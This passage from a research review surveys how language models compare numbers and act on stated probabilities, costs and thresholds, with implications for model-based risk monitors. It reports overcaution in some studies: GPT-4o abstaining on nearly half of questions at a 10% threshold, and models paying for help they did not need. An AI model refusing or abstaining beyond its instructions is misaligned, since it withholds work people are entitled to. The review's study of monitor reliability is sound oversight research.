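The compressed scale also has jumps where numbers gain a digit. In his study of categorical perception, Cacioli tested six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families on the numbers from 4 to 20. A logarithmic scale with a fixed extra distance between single-digit and two-digit numbers fitted better than a smooth one in every model, at every layer in his main analysis. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as an ordinary step nearby. There was no such jump at 15. The effect was several times stronger between 99 and 100.

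Most of these models use one more token for 10 than for 9, but this can't fully explain the jump, because Llama 3 uses one token for each and still shows it. Another cause could be that people use single-digit and two-digit numbers differently in text. Cacioli found no jump between temperatures that people would call cold and hot, so a difference in meaning alone was not enough to produce one.

The jump also affected the models' confidence when they picked the larger of two numbers. Four of the models were right at least 99.9% of the time, but they were more confident about pairs on opposite sides of the boundary than about equally distant pairs on the same side.

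On a severity scale from 1 to 10, only the top score has two digits. If the same jump occurs when a model reads ratings, the step from 9 to 10 would look larger than the step from 8 to 9, whereas logarithmic compression alone would make the step from 9 to 10 look slightly smaller. Cacioli's sentences contained no ratings, so this is still a prediction. Running the same audit with a scale from 1 to 9 would be an easy way to test it.

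### Similar as numbers or similar as strings

In all these experiments, the researchers looked for size or digits separately. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, measured how models mix the two. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, a million ratings per model. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

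They then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance. One is *string edit distance*, the smallest number of characters that you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The other is a numerical distance based on logarithms. Apart from a tiny constant that allows for zero, its formula is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp(−|log(*x*/*y*)|),

which works out as one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. Take 785 and its two neighbours 685 and 791. The number 685 differs from 785 in one digit, so its edit distance is 1, while 791 differs in two digits and has an edit distance of 2. Numerically, 791 is much closer, at a distance of 0.008 against 0.127 for 685.

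A weighted mix of the two distances accounted for about 73% of the variation in the ratings on average (R-squared of 0.726), compared with about 61% for numerical distance alone and about 21% for edit distance alone. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the logarithmic numerical distance with the ordinary gap between the numbers, the mix accounted for 57%, so the ratings show compression.

The models might simply have been unsure what "similar" meant, since 685 does look like 785. Marjieh and colleagues therefore labelled the inputs in the way a programmer would, as int(785) for a whole number or str(785) for a string of characters. The labels shifted the ratings in the expected directions but did not separate the two meanings:

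| Label | Explained by numerical distance | Explained by edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 61% | 21% |
| whole number | 65% | 16% |
| string | 41% | 31% |

The mixture of numerical and string distance also exists inside Llama 3.1 8B, the one model that could be examined in this way. A probe trained on its hidden states to predict the numerical distance between two numbers produced outputs that correlated at 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The two distances correlate at only 0.27 with each other, so the probe had also picked up some information about the strings. Llama's tokens for 685 and 785 don't reveal the digits the numbers share, so the model must have learned the resemblance from text.

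For decisions, the most relevant experiment is a choice between test tubes. The model needs a compound at about 785 parts per million and has to choose between a tube at 685 and one at 791, whichever is closer. Marjieh and colleagues built thousands of such questions, always with one wrong option that looked like the target and one right option that was numerically closer. They swapped the order of the options and repeated the test with five-digit numbers, for example a target of 22565 with options of 12565 and 28743. The average error rates were:

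| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

The other three models fell between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. With five digits, the smallest Llama did little better than chance. This may be partly because Llama splits 22565 into 225|65 and 12565 into 125|65, so the wrong option shares a whole token with the target.

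A model's similarity ratings seem to be a poor guide to its decisions. Edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in Llama 3.1 70B's, yet GPT-4o made almost no errors with the test tubes. Perhaps the word "concentration" was enough to keep the look of the numbers from affecting GPT-4o's answers.

All six models date from 2024 and were prompted to answer with only a number, which left no room for written reasoning. Marjieh and colleagues expect that reasoning models might behave differently. But a small model used as a cheap monitor could face the same kind of choice. For example, it might have to find the past case whose risk score was closest to 0.785 when the records contained 0.685 and 0.791.

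### Do close numbers cause more errors?

If models compare numbers by their place on a compressed line, they should make more mistakes when the numbers are close. Levy and Geva found no such pattern in Llama 3 8B. They gave it pairs of numbers below 1000 that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171, and asked which was larger. Pairs that differ in the units digit are at most 9 apart, so they should have been the hardest, and pairs that differ in the hundreds digit the easiest. The model was wrong on 6% of the units pairs, 3% of the tens pairs and 8% of the hundreds pairs. Levy and Geva describe these errors as roughly evenly spread. The rates are less even than that, since 8% is more than twice 3%, but they don't fall steadily as the gap grows.

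Other researchers did find that the distance between numbers matters. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023), GPT-3 was more confident of the right answer when the numbers were further apart. GPT-3 was too certain when asked directly, so the effect appeared only when the researchers assigned the numbers to *x* and *y* and asked about the letters. Cacioli asked Llama 3 8B to compare quantities that were worded differently, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Its accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% greater to 89% when it was three times as great. He estimated that the model needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart reliably, which is within the human range of 10% to 25%, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a margin from 4% to 36%.

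Most of the conflict comes from the differences between these tasks. A model given 121 and 171 can compare them digit by digit without working out how large either number is. It can't do that with "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", where it has to convert one of them or estimate both. In Cacioli's tests, the same Llama model that did poorly on mixed wordings got 99.9% of plain digit pairs right, leaving almost no errors that the closeness of the numbers could explain. The distance effects that Shah and Hu found don't contradict Levy and Geva either, because those effects concern how similar the stored numbers are, and neither team asked a model to pick the larger number.

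Some of the disagreement remains. Mistral 7B stores numbers on much the same compressed scale as Llama, but its accuracy with mixed wordings depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. On plain digits, Cacioli found that Mistral scored 50% in one test, where it favoured one answer position, and at least 99.9% in another. The way a question is set up can evidently affect accuracy far more than how close the numbers are.

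A compressed sense of size would probably be too rough to tell a score of 0.73 from a threshold of 0.7. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that sizes recovered by probes became unreliable for comparing numbers that differ by less than a factor of two, and 0.73 and 0.7 differ by a factor of only 1.04. A model that consistently gets such comparisons right is probably using the numbers' digits or some other more exact code.

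### Why a resemblance does not show a shared mechanism

Models and people could have similar number lines for different reasons. A model's number line may come from how often people write each number. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that small ones are far more common than large ones, with frequency falling in a regular curve. According to efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, a system with limited capacity does best to represent common values more finely, and for frequencies like these the best scale is roughly logarithmic. A network trained to predict text might therefore develop a compressed scale without anything like the brain circuits people use for quantities. Cacioli did not retrain a model on text with different frequencies, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

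Storing quantities on a compressed scale also does not guarantee that a model can use that scale. Cacioli found compressed scales for durations and distances that were as clear as the one for numbers. But when he asked Llama and Mistral which of two durations or distances was greater, both did no better than chance. The mixed units may partly explain this, since the models did not store "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" as the same duration.

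Researchers can test whether a model uses a code by changing the code and checking whether the answers change, as Levy and Geva did with the digit circles. Cacioli shifted Llama's hidden states in the direction of larger numbers. At layer 5, this affected the model's answers about four times as much as a shift in a random direction, though the change was less than three percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the shift had barely more effect than a random one. Layer 23 therefore seems to contribute little to the comparison, although the model might use the information there in a way that a shift in a single direction can't reveal.

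In other comparisons, models do appear to rely on a stored size. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues asked models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They found a small part of the hidden state that encoded the numerical attribute, such as a birth year, and altering it changed the models' answers. The same method could show whether a monitor uses a compressed scale when it compares 0.90 with 0.95. A researcher would change the stored size of one score, keep its digits the same as far as possible, and see whether the monitor's decision changed.

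## Errors in comparing two scores

The best-known comparison error in language models is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A ChatGPT user described it in an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Issue with Number Comparison in ChatGPT*. In November 2024, Yang and colleagues listed it among the surprising mistakes of models that could already handle college mathematics. In oversight, software that averages ratings might give one transcript 9.9 and another 9.11, and a model asked to pick the worse one might send the wrong transcript to a reviewer.

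### Why 9.11 can look larger

The usual explanation for why a model judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 is the way the numbers are split into tokens. If the tokenizer groups up to three digits together, 9.11 ends in the token 11 and 9.9 ends in the token 9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) states as fact that the model compares these last tokens and treats 9.11 as larger because 11 is larger than 9, but it does not test this directly.

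A model could make the same mistake with any tokenizer if it read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, treating .11 as eleven and .9 as nine. Children often do this when they first learn decimals.

Alternatively, the model may have learned an ordering in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. Python 3.11 is newer than Python 3.9, section 9.11 of a manual follows section 9.9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. This explanation overlaps with the whole-number one, since a model could learn from version numbers to read the digits after the point as a whole number.

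Token boundaries can't fully explain why models misjudge which of two decimals is larger. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger and let it reason in writing first. It wrote that the whole-number parts match, and that .11 is larger than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. But Qwen models use one token per digit, so the input was 9|.|1|1 and 9|.|8, with no token for 11. The model must have combined the two 1s into eleven, since comparing the first tokens that differ, 1 and 8, would have given the right answer.

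This is a single case, which Wu and colleagues chose to show that training the model to use tools helps. The trained version compared the numbers in Python and got it right. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always describe how it reached its answer. Still, one case is enough to show that the error doesn't require a token for 11. Three-digit tokens may make it more likely in other models.

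### One question in three formats

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. The model answered incorrectly in a question-and-answer format and in its official chat format, but correctly in a plainer format. The tokens for the two numbers were the same each time, so they alone can't explain the errors.

Sandoval then looked for the source of the error in the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Copying their output at layer 10 from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction produced the error. Copying the output of any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads was enough, but copying from odd-numbered heads never worked. Sandoval suggests that language models may generally divide their work between even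 and odd heads.

That claim goes far beyond the evidence. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but always with the same question and at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. The 1,000 runs therefore amount to little more than one observation. The appendix also contradicts the main text by giving a question-and-answer prompt as the successful format. A comparison with other models lists error rates such as 25% for Mistral 7B and 95% for Pythia 160M from ten runs each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

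Sandoval tried four other pairs of decimals, which help more in judging the explanations. In all five pairs, a model would choose wrongly if it read the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers or compared only the last tokens. Yet Llama got three pairs right in both formats tested (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25). It failed on 9.8 and 9.11 and on 10.9 and 10.11, and the repair worked only for 9.8 and 9.11. Both failures involve a number ending in .11. Familiar dates or version numbers might explain that (Apple released Mac OS X 10.11 two years after 10.9), but with only two failures it could easily be a coincidence.

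### Results from newer models

The problem persisted in September 2025. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a user gave four versions of GPT-5 the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11 fifty times each. The chat version, which does not reason before it answers, was right 4 times. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was right 47 times, and two smaller versions were right every time. Line breaks also affected the chat version, which got about 45% right with the prompt on one line and about 10% with the same text on three. Another user found that the model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right.

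*GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, an undated post from the United Nations University, describes a similar test of GPT-5 in Microsoft 365. When solving 10.9 = x + 10.11, the model answered −0.21 in one mode and gave the correct answer, 0.79, in another mode, where it ran code. The wrong answer is exactly 1 less than the right one. The model seems to have worked out .90 − .11 correctly and then subtracted an extra 1, perhaps because it had already taken 10.11 to be the larger number. Reading the decimals as whole numbers would have given 9 − 11 = −2, and so an answer like −0.02.

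In August 2026, Ni reported tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on number tasks of increasing length. Claude compared decimals with at least 90% accuracy at much greater lengths than the other two did. Ni attributes this to the tokenizers, but the models also differ in their training. If Claude still groups digits from the right, its tokenizer should make decimals harder to compare, because this grouping makes the place values of tokens after the decimal point less consistent.

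Models handle numbers more accurately when they reason more, but they also use more tokens. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right with minimal reasoning and 98.4% with maximal reasoning. Ni found that Gemini 3's higher reasoning setting added about 9 percentage points on a group of tasks with unusually long numbers, including comparison. But across the benchmark that setting used 21 times as many tokens, which would be expensive for a monitor that checks every action. Newer models have replaced all of these, so anyone who plans to use a current model to read scores should test it on a few hundred pairs in the format it will receive.

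### The same size in two notations

A model can't compare two numbers in different notations by reading their digits from left to right. In *LLMs Know More about Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested whether models could pick the larger of two numbers when one was in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation, such as 5.7 × 10^2 (570) and 580. They included one solved example in the prompt and asked for only the answer, which left no room for written reasoning.

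On 1,600 test questions, GPT-4.1 was right 94.2% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 92.1%. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did much worse, although linear probes on their hidden states usually identified the larger number. The last two columns show how the models answered after further training:

| Model | Answers | Probe | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
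| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Guessing gives 50%, and some of the models were hardly comparing the numbers. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the answer in the solved example, and it switched positions when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. Mistral showed the same habit less strongly, as did DeepSeek's version of Llama. Giving up to five examples, with the answer in alternating positions, improved every model and eliminated the habit in Llama 2 and Mistral, but not in DeepSeek's Llama. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing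 the Shortcut* (2025) reports a similar bias in small models that compared entities by a numerical attribute. These models sometimes chose based on the order in which the question named the entities, even when their own numbers pointed to the other answer. Larger models tended to follow their numbers.

The models still struggled to compare close numbers after seeing five examples. When the numbers differed by less than about 7%, the small models did little better than guessing, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were right 75% to 85% of the time. A risk of 7.3 × 10^−1 and a threshold of 0.7 are that close, so GPT-4.1's overall accuracy of 94% overstates how reliable it is where a threshold matters most.

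Yuchi and colleagues also write, in a footnote and without data, that models compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. That can't be true of every model and every prompt. Llama 3 8B got some whole-number pairs wrong in Levy and Geva's tests, and models have also wrongly compared 9.8 and 9.11, which share a notation. The weaker claim that models compare numbers more accurately when the notation is the same fits the evidence well.

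### What the probes can show

A probe can pick the larger number even if the model has never compared the two. Suppose the hidden state stores log *a* along one direction and log *b* along another. A linear probe can subtract one from the other and check the sign, because

log *a* − log *b* > 0 exactly when *a* > *b*.

In that case the probe compares the numbers, and the model has only stored them. But four of the seven models probably do compare the numbers internally. For those four, the probe stayed fairly accurate on close pairs, even though separate estimates of the two sizes were too rough to show which was larger.

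The comparison also favoured the probe, which learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the model had one example in its prompt. In addition, a model can only use information that appears early enough for later layers to act on it, and probes for numbers in scientific notation worked best near the end of the network, when few layers remain. Models whose first three layers gave better probe results also answered more accurately, which fits this explanation, though seven models are a small sample. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not alter the hidden states to see whether the answers changed.

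Further training on the comparison task (fine-tuning), using the same 8,000 pairs, raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, closing most of the gap. Much of the original failure therefore came from the models not knowing how to do the task from a single example, rather than from lacking information about the numbers.

The researchers then trained each model and its probe together. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct text. They added a small share of the probe's own loss:

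total loss = text loss + 0.02 × probe loss.

The second term pushes the model towards hidden states that make the larger number easier to identify with the probe. It raised average accuracy by a further 3.2 points, to 94.8%, removing 38% of the remaining errors. The gain ranged from 11 points for DeepSeek's Qwen model to almost nothing for Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 lost 0.6 points.

Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore the obvious first step for someone who runs a small open model and can't avoid mixed notations. But the test pairs were of the same kind as the training pairs, and every number was at least 10. The experiment included no percentages and no negative exponents, which scientific notation needs for scores between 0 and 1.

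### One risk reported by two monitors

Suppose two monitors check the same coding agent and report the same risk, one as 0.07 and the other as 7%. A third model has to escalate the case if either risk is above 0.1, and to flag any disagreement between the monitors. It should do neither here, because the two scores are equal and below 0.1.

If one monitor reports a risk of 7% and the model overlooks the percent sign, it compares 7 with the threshold of 0.1 and escalates by mistake. If a second monitor reports the same risk as 0.07, the model also finds a hundredfold disagreement between two scores that are equal. The model could make the same mistake with 7e-2, programmers' shorthand for 7 × 10^−2, if it noticed only the 7. Judging scores by how similar they look would not help, since 0.07 is one deletion away from 0.7 but four edits away from 7%. Overlooking the percent sign in the threshold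 is more dangerous. If the threshold is written as 10% and a monitor reports 0.73, a model that compares 0.73 with 10 will let a very risky case through.

Models do make mistakes of this kind, although the evidence comes from word problems. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open models problems that stated the same quantity as a decimal, a fraction, a percentage, a number word, in scientific notation or in converted units. Accuracy was 96.9% to 99.6%, but the models answered every version of a problem correctly only 84.8% to 98.1% of the time. Some drop is inevitable, because each extra version is another chance to go wrong. Mistral Small 4 showed the clearest weakness. It got only 69.9% right when the units had been converted, and it made 265 errors that were off by an exact power of ten, which is the same type of error as dropping a percent sign.

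*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that language models calculate less accurately with less common number formats, such as 22_436,447 for 22,436.447. A monitor that writes 0.73 as 0,73, as many Europeans do, might cause a similar problem.

When Atta-Duncan's models gave the same answer to every version of a question, they were almost never wrong. But in a separate experiment with 9,000 calls, checking whether a model's answers agreed across notations worked no better for catching these errors than checking across different wordings, and it raised many more false alarms.

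A simpler approach is to write every score in the same notation, with the same number of decimal places, before giving it to a model. The third model would then receive 0.07, 0.07 and a threshold of 0.10. The two scores are identical as text, and their digits line up with the threshold's, so the model can compare them place by place. This also avoids pairs such as 9.9 and 9.11, which become 9.90 and 9.11. However, models that compare numbers almost perfectly can still make poor decisions with them.

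Ordinary code should do the conversion, but it needs the unit of each score. A bare 7 could be a percentage or a severity on a scale of 1 to 10, so each monitor should report its unit in a separate field. The code also has to recognise every notation that the monitors use. Atta-Duncan's strict answer-checking program did not accept scientific notation with a multiplication sign, which caused most of what first looked like a collapse in the models' consistency. In an oversight pipeline, a program with the same limitation might discard 7 × 10^−2 or keep only the 7. The conversion code should therefore report an error whenever it can't read the whole score.

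## Acting on stated probabilities, costs and thresholds

A model that correctly identifies a risk of 0.73 as larger than 0.7 still has to decide what to do. The right decision may depend on how serious a mistake would be, or on how reliable a human reviewer is. Small open models are much worse at weighing such numbers than at comparing them, and some larger models have made similar mistakes.

### When to pay for an expert

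The most direct evidence comes from *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice exam questions. A model could pick one of four answers itself or consult an expert, whose answer would then count as its own. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, but consulting the expert subtracted a fixed fee and a waiting charge from the score. The prompt stated these deductions and how often the expert was right. The study tested 54 combinations of expert accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), fee (up to 0.2 points) and waiting charge (up to 1.5 points).

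The better choice is the one with the higher *expected score*, the average result of an action with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the model's own chance of being right is *p*, answering alone is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

An expert with accuracy *a* and total cost *c* is worth *a* − *c*, because the model pays whether or not the expert is right. The model should therefore ask only if

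*p* < *a* − *c*.

If the expert's accuracy is 0.80 and the cost of asking is 0.10, the threshold is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A model should therefore ask the expert when its confidence in its own answer is 65%, and answer without asking when it is 75%.

When the waiting penalty is 1.5 points, a model doesn't need a probability to decide that it should answer on its own, because its own wrong answer scores 0 and a correct answer from the expert scores at most −0.5. All seven models still asked for help, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%.

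At the lower waiting costs, the models asked for help more often on questions they were less sure of, but they hardly responded to the numbers in the prompt, or responded in the wrong direction. You et al. used a separate prompt that didn't mention the expert to estimate how sure each model was about each question, then calculated how often it should have asked for help. Raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced requests by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models they rose by 12 to 14 points. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 points, but the changes ranged from −4 to +6.

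The wording of the prompt is a more likely cause than a preference for correct answers over points. Adding that the expert replies after 0 seconds, with no points deducted, raised requests in five of the seven models, by up to 23 percentage points. If the models had put correct answers ahead of points, they should at least have favored an expert who is right 95% of the time over one who is right 60% of the time, and they barely did.

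The seven models were Qwen2.5-7B, four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 4 E4B and SmolLM3 3B. All had reasoning switched off and gave their choice as a single digit, so they could not write out a subtraction. You and colleagues also ran a simpler version on 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the 46 clearly asked for help more than 5% of the time, and 16 clearly did so more than half the time, so the problem is common but not universal. The models answered in different formats, and some got only 100 questions at each cost, so these results are a poor basis for ranking them.

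### From comparing numbers to choosing an action

To find out where the decisions went wrong, You et al. removed the exam questions and gave the seven models 400 combinations of numbers. Each combination included the model's own chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost of asking the expert.

| Task | Accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|
| Find the cost in the prompt | 97.4–100% |
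| Find the model's own chance of being right | 53.7–100% |
| Pick the larger of two numbers | 98.5–100% |
| Pick the action with the higher expected score | 58.5–69.0% |
| Pick that action when the prompt gives both expected scores | 83.4–99.7% |

When the models had to work out the expected scores themselves, they did only a little better than the 50% they would have scored by always choosing the same action. Suppose the prompt gives 0.75 for the model, 0.80 for the expert and 0.10 for the cost. A model that compares 0.75 with 0.80 wrongly picks the expert. It should first subtract the cost from the expert's 0.80, then compare 0.75 with 0.70. When the prompt supplies 0.75 and 0.70, the model only has to compare them, which the models already did well. They failed when they had to do the calculation themselves, or because nothing indicated that one was needed. At least one model also had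 trouble telling which percentage was its own. The test left out combinations in which the two expected scores were within 0.05 of each other, so decisions close to a threshold would probably be even harder.

Giving the models the expected scores worked less well when they also had to answer an exam question. In three of the models, a small table showing the model's confidence and the value of consulting lowered accuracy on science questions by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length lowered it much less. The lost accuracy mostly cancelled out any improvement in the decisions, and the models' overall change in score ranged from a loss of 0.265 points per question to a gain of 0.026.

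Code that writes "above the threshold" into a monitor's prompt might likewise make the monitor worse at reading the transcript. Results from small models answering science questions can't show whether this happens in a real monitor, but a developer could check by running the monitor on the same transcripts with and without the added line.

### Training the decision or moving it into code

You et al. also trained three of the models to make better decisions. They measured *regret*, the expected points a model loses by not choosing the better action. On new questions with costs similar to those in training, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.10–0.13 points per question to 0.02–0.04.

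The trained models were also less consistent. An expert with accuracy 0.80 and cost 0.10 is worth the same as one with accuracy 0.90 and cost 0.20, so a model should treat the two offers alike. The researchers grouped such equivalent offers in threes. The models made different decisions within 5% to 10% of the groups before training and within 11% to 31% after.

This inconsistency is partly a side effect of improvement. A model that always asks for help is perfectly consistent, and the untrained models rarely switched between asking and answering as the offer changed. Once they began to respond to the numbers, they could respond unevenly. But a model that had learned to subtract the cost from the accuracy would treat equivalent offers the same way, so training seems to have taught a rough approximation of that calculation. The approximation didn't always extend to higher costs, and when the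 waiting cost rose above the range used in training, SmolLM3's regret was higher than before training.

In another experiment, eight small models answered 2,000 trivia questions and could consult Qwen3-32B, which was right 64% of the time. Ordinary code compared each model's estimated chance of being right with 0.64 minus the cost of consulting, then selected one of two answers the model had already written. This earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. A single accuracy figure for each model worked as well as a separate confidence estimate for every question. Much of the gain therefore probably came from refusing help when it cost too much, which requires little knowledge of the question.

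### What penalty sets a threshold of 90%?

A designer can also set a threshold through a penalty for mistakes. Suppose a model scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*k* for a wrong answer. If it is right with probability *p*, the expected score of answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, set *t* = *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for the penalty:

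*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For a threshold of *t* = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. The expected score from answering is therefore 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.50 points when the model's confidence is 95%, and 0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.50 points when it is 85%. At 90%, answering and not answering have the same expected score. The penalty rises from 1 point at *t* = 0.5 to 99 points at *t* = 0.99.

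For a monitor, clearing an action is like answering, and sending it to a human reviewer is like abstaining. If wrongly clearing an action does nine times as much harm as correctly clearing one does good, the monitor should clear only actions it is more than 90% sure are harmless.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed stating such a penalty in test instructions, so that models would gain nothing by guessing. (The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but it should be 3, since a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67%.) The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), awards *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so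 answering is worth *p* − *t*. All three have the same break-even point, and none helps a model that misjudges its chance of being right.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models under their 2026 rule, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises the results. All four abstained more as *t* rose, so the threshold did affect them. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored lower than if it had abstained on every question. Under this rule, a model scores that low only if it is right less often than *t* on the questions it answers, so when told to answer only above 90% confidence, all four were right on less than 90% of the questions they answered.

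Models can also be too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with four options and told them to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions. It should have answered them all, because the most likely of four options has at least a 25% chance of being right. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings of the prompt, and 13 produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%.

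Moon shows how misleading a high abstention rate can be. He tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training, on short factual questions. The prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' rule. In some runs Moon added a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold itself from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect, as these results for the finished models and two others show:

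| Model | No added line, *t* = 0.5 | No added line, *t* = 0.9 | Added line, *t* = 0.5 | Added line, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

With the added line, OLMo 3 abstained almost as often at *t* = 0.5 as at *t* = 0.9, so someone who saw only the 0.9 run might wrongly conclude that it was obeying a strict threshold. Without the added line, the models on average abstained less when the threshold was higher. On about 40% of questions, one version of a model made decisions that no fixed level of confidence could explain, such as abstaining at a lower threshold but answering at a higher one.

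The nearly constant abstention rates with the added line are harder to interpret. A model that abstains on 97% of questions at *t* = 0.5 has little room to abstain more at 0.9, and it would be following the rule if it estimated its chance of being correct at less than 50% on almost every question. That can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room to abstain more and their rates barely changed.

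Moon then removed the need to estimate a probability. He showed each model one of its own answers, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On his measure, 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182, which is still low, when the prompt contained no actual question. Part of the failure is that Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied on their own opinion of the answer about as much as on the stated probability. Relying partly on its own opinion might be useful in a monitor that reads another monitor's score, but not in one instructed to apply the score as written.

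A model that can apply a threshold to a stated probability may still not apply one to its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on Moon's measure and Phi-4 scored 0.31, yet their abstention rates changed by only about 3 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

Training helped in part. After Moon trained OLMo 3 on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon asked for a reply of a few words, this version went back to answering 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5%. A developer who trains a monitor to follow a threshold would need to retest it after every change to the prompt.

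Applying the threshold in code avoids this sensitivity, but the outcome still depends on the probability supplied. Moon converted the models' judgments of their own answers into probabilities using one set of trivia questions, then applied a threshold of 0.75 to a different set. This performed worse than adding the "I abstain" line.

### Separating the decision from the rest of the task

An earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), examined whether models fail because they can't weigh payoffs or because they have too much else to do. It tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families, all since replaced by newer models. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on graduate-level science questions, but 93% to 99% of the time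 when Wu and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a plain gamble on four boxes.

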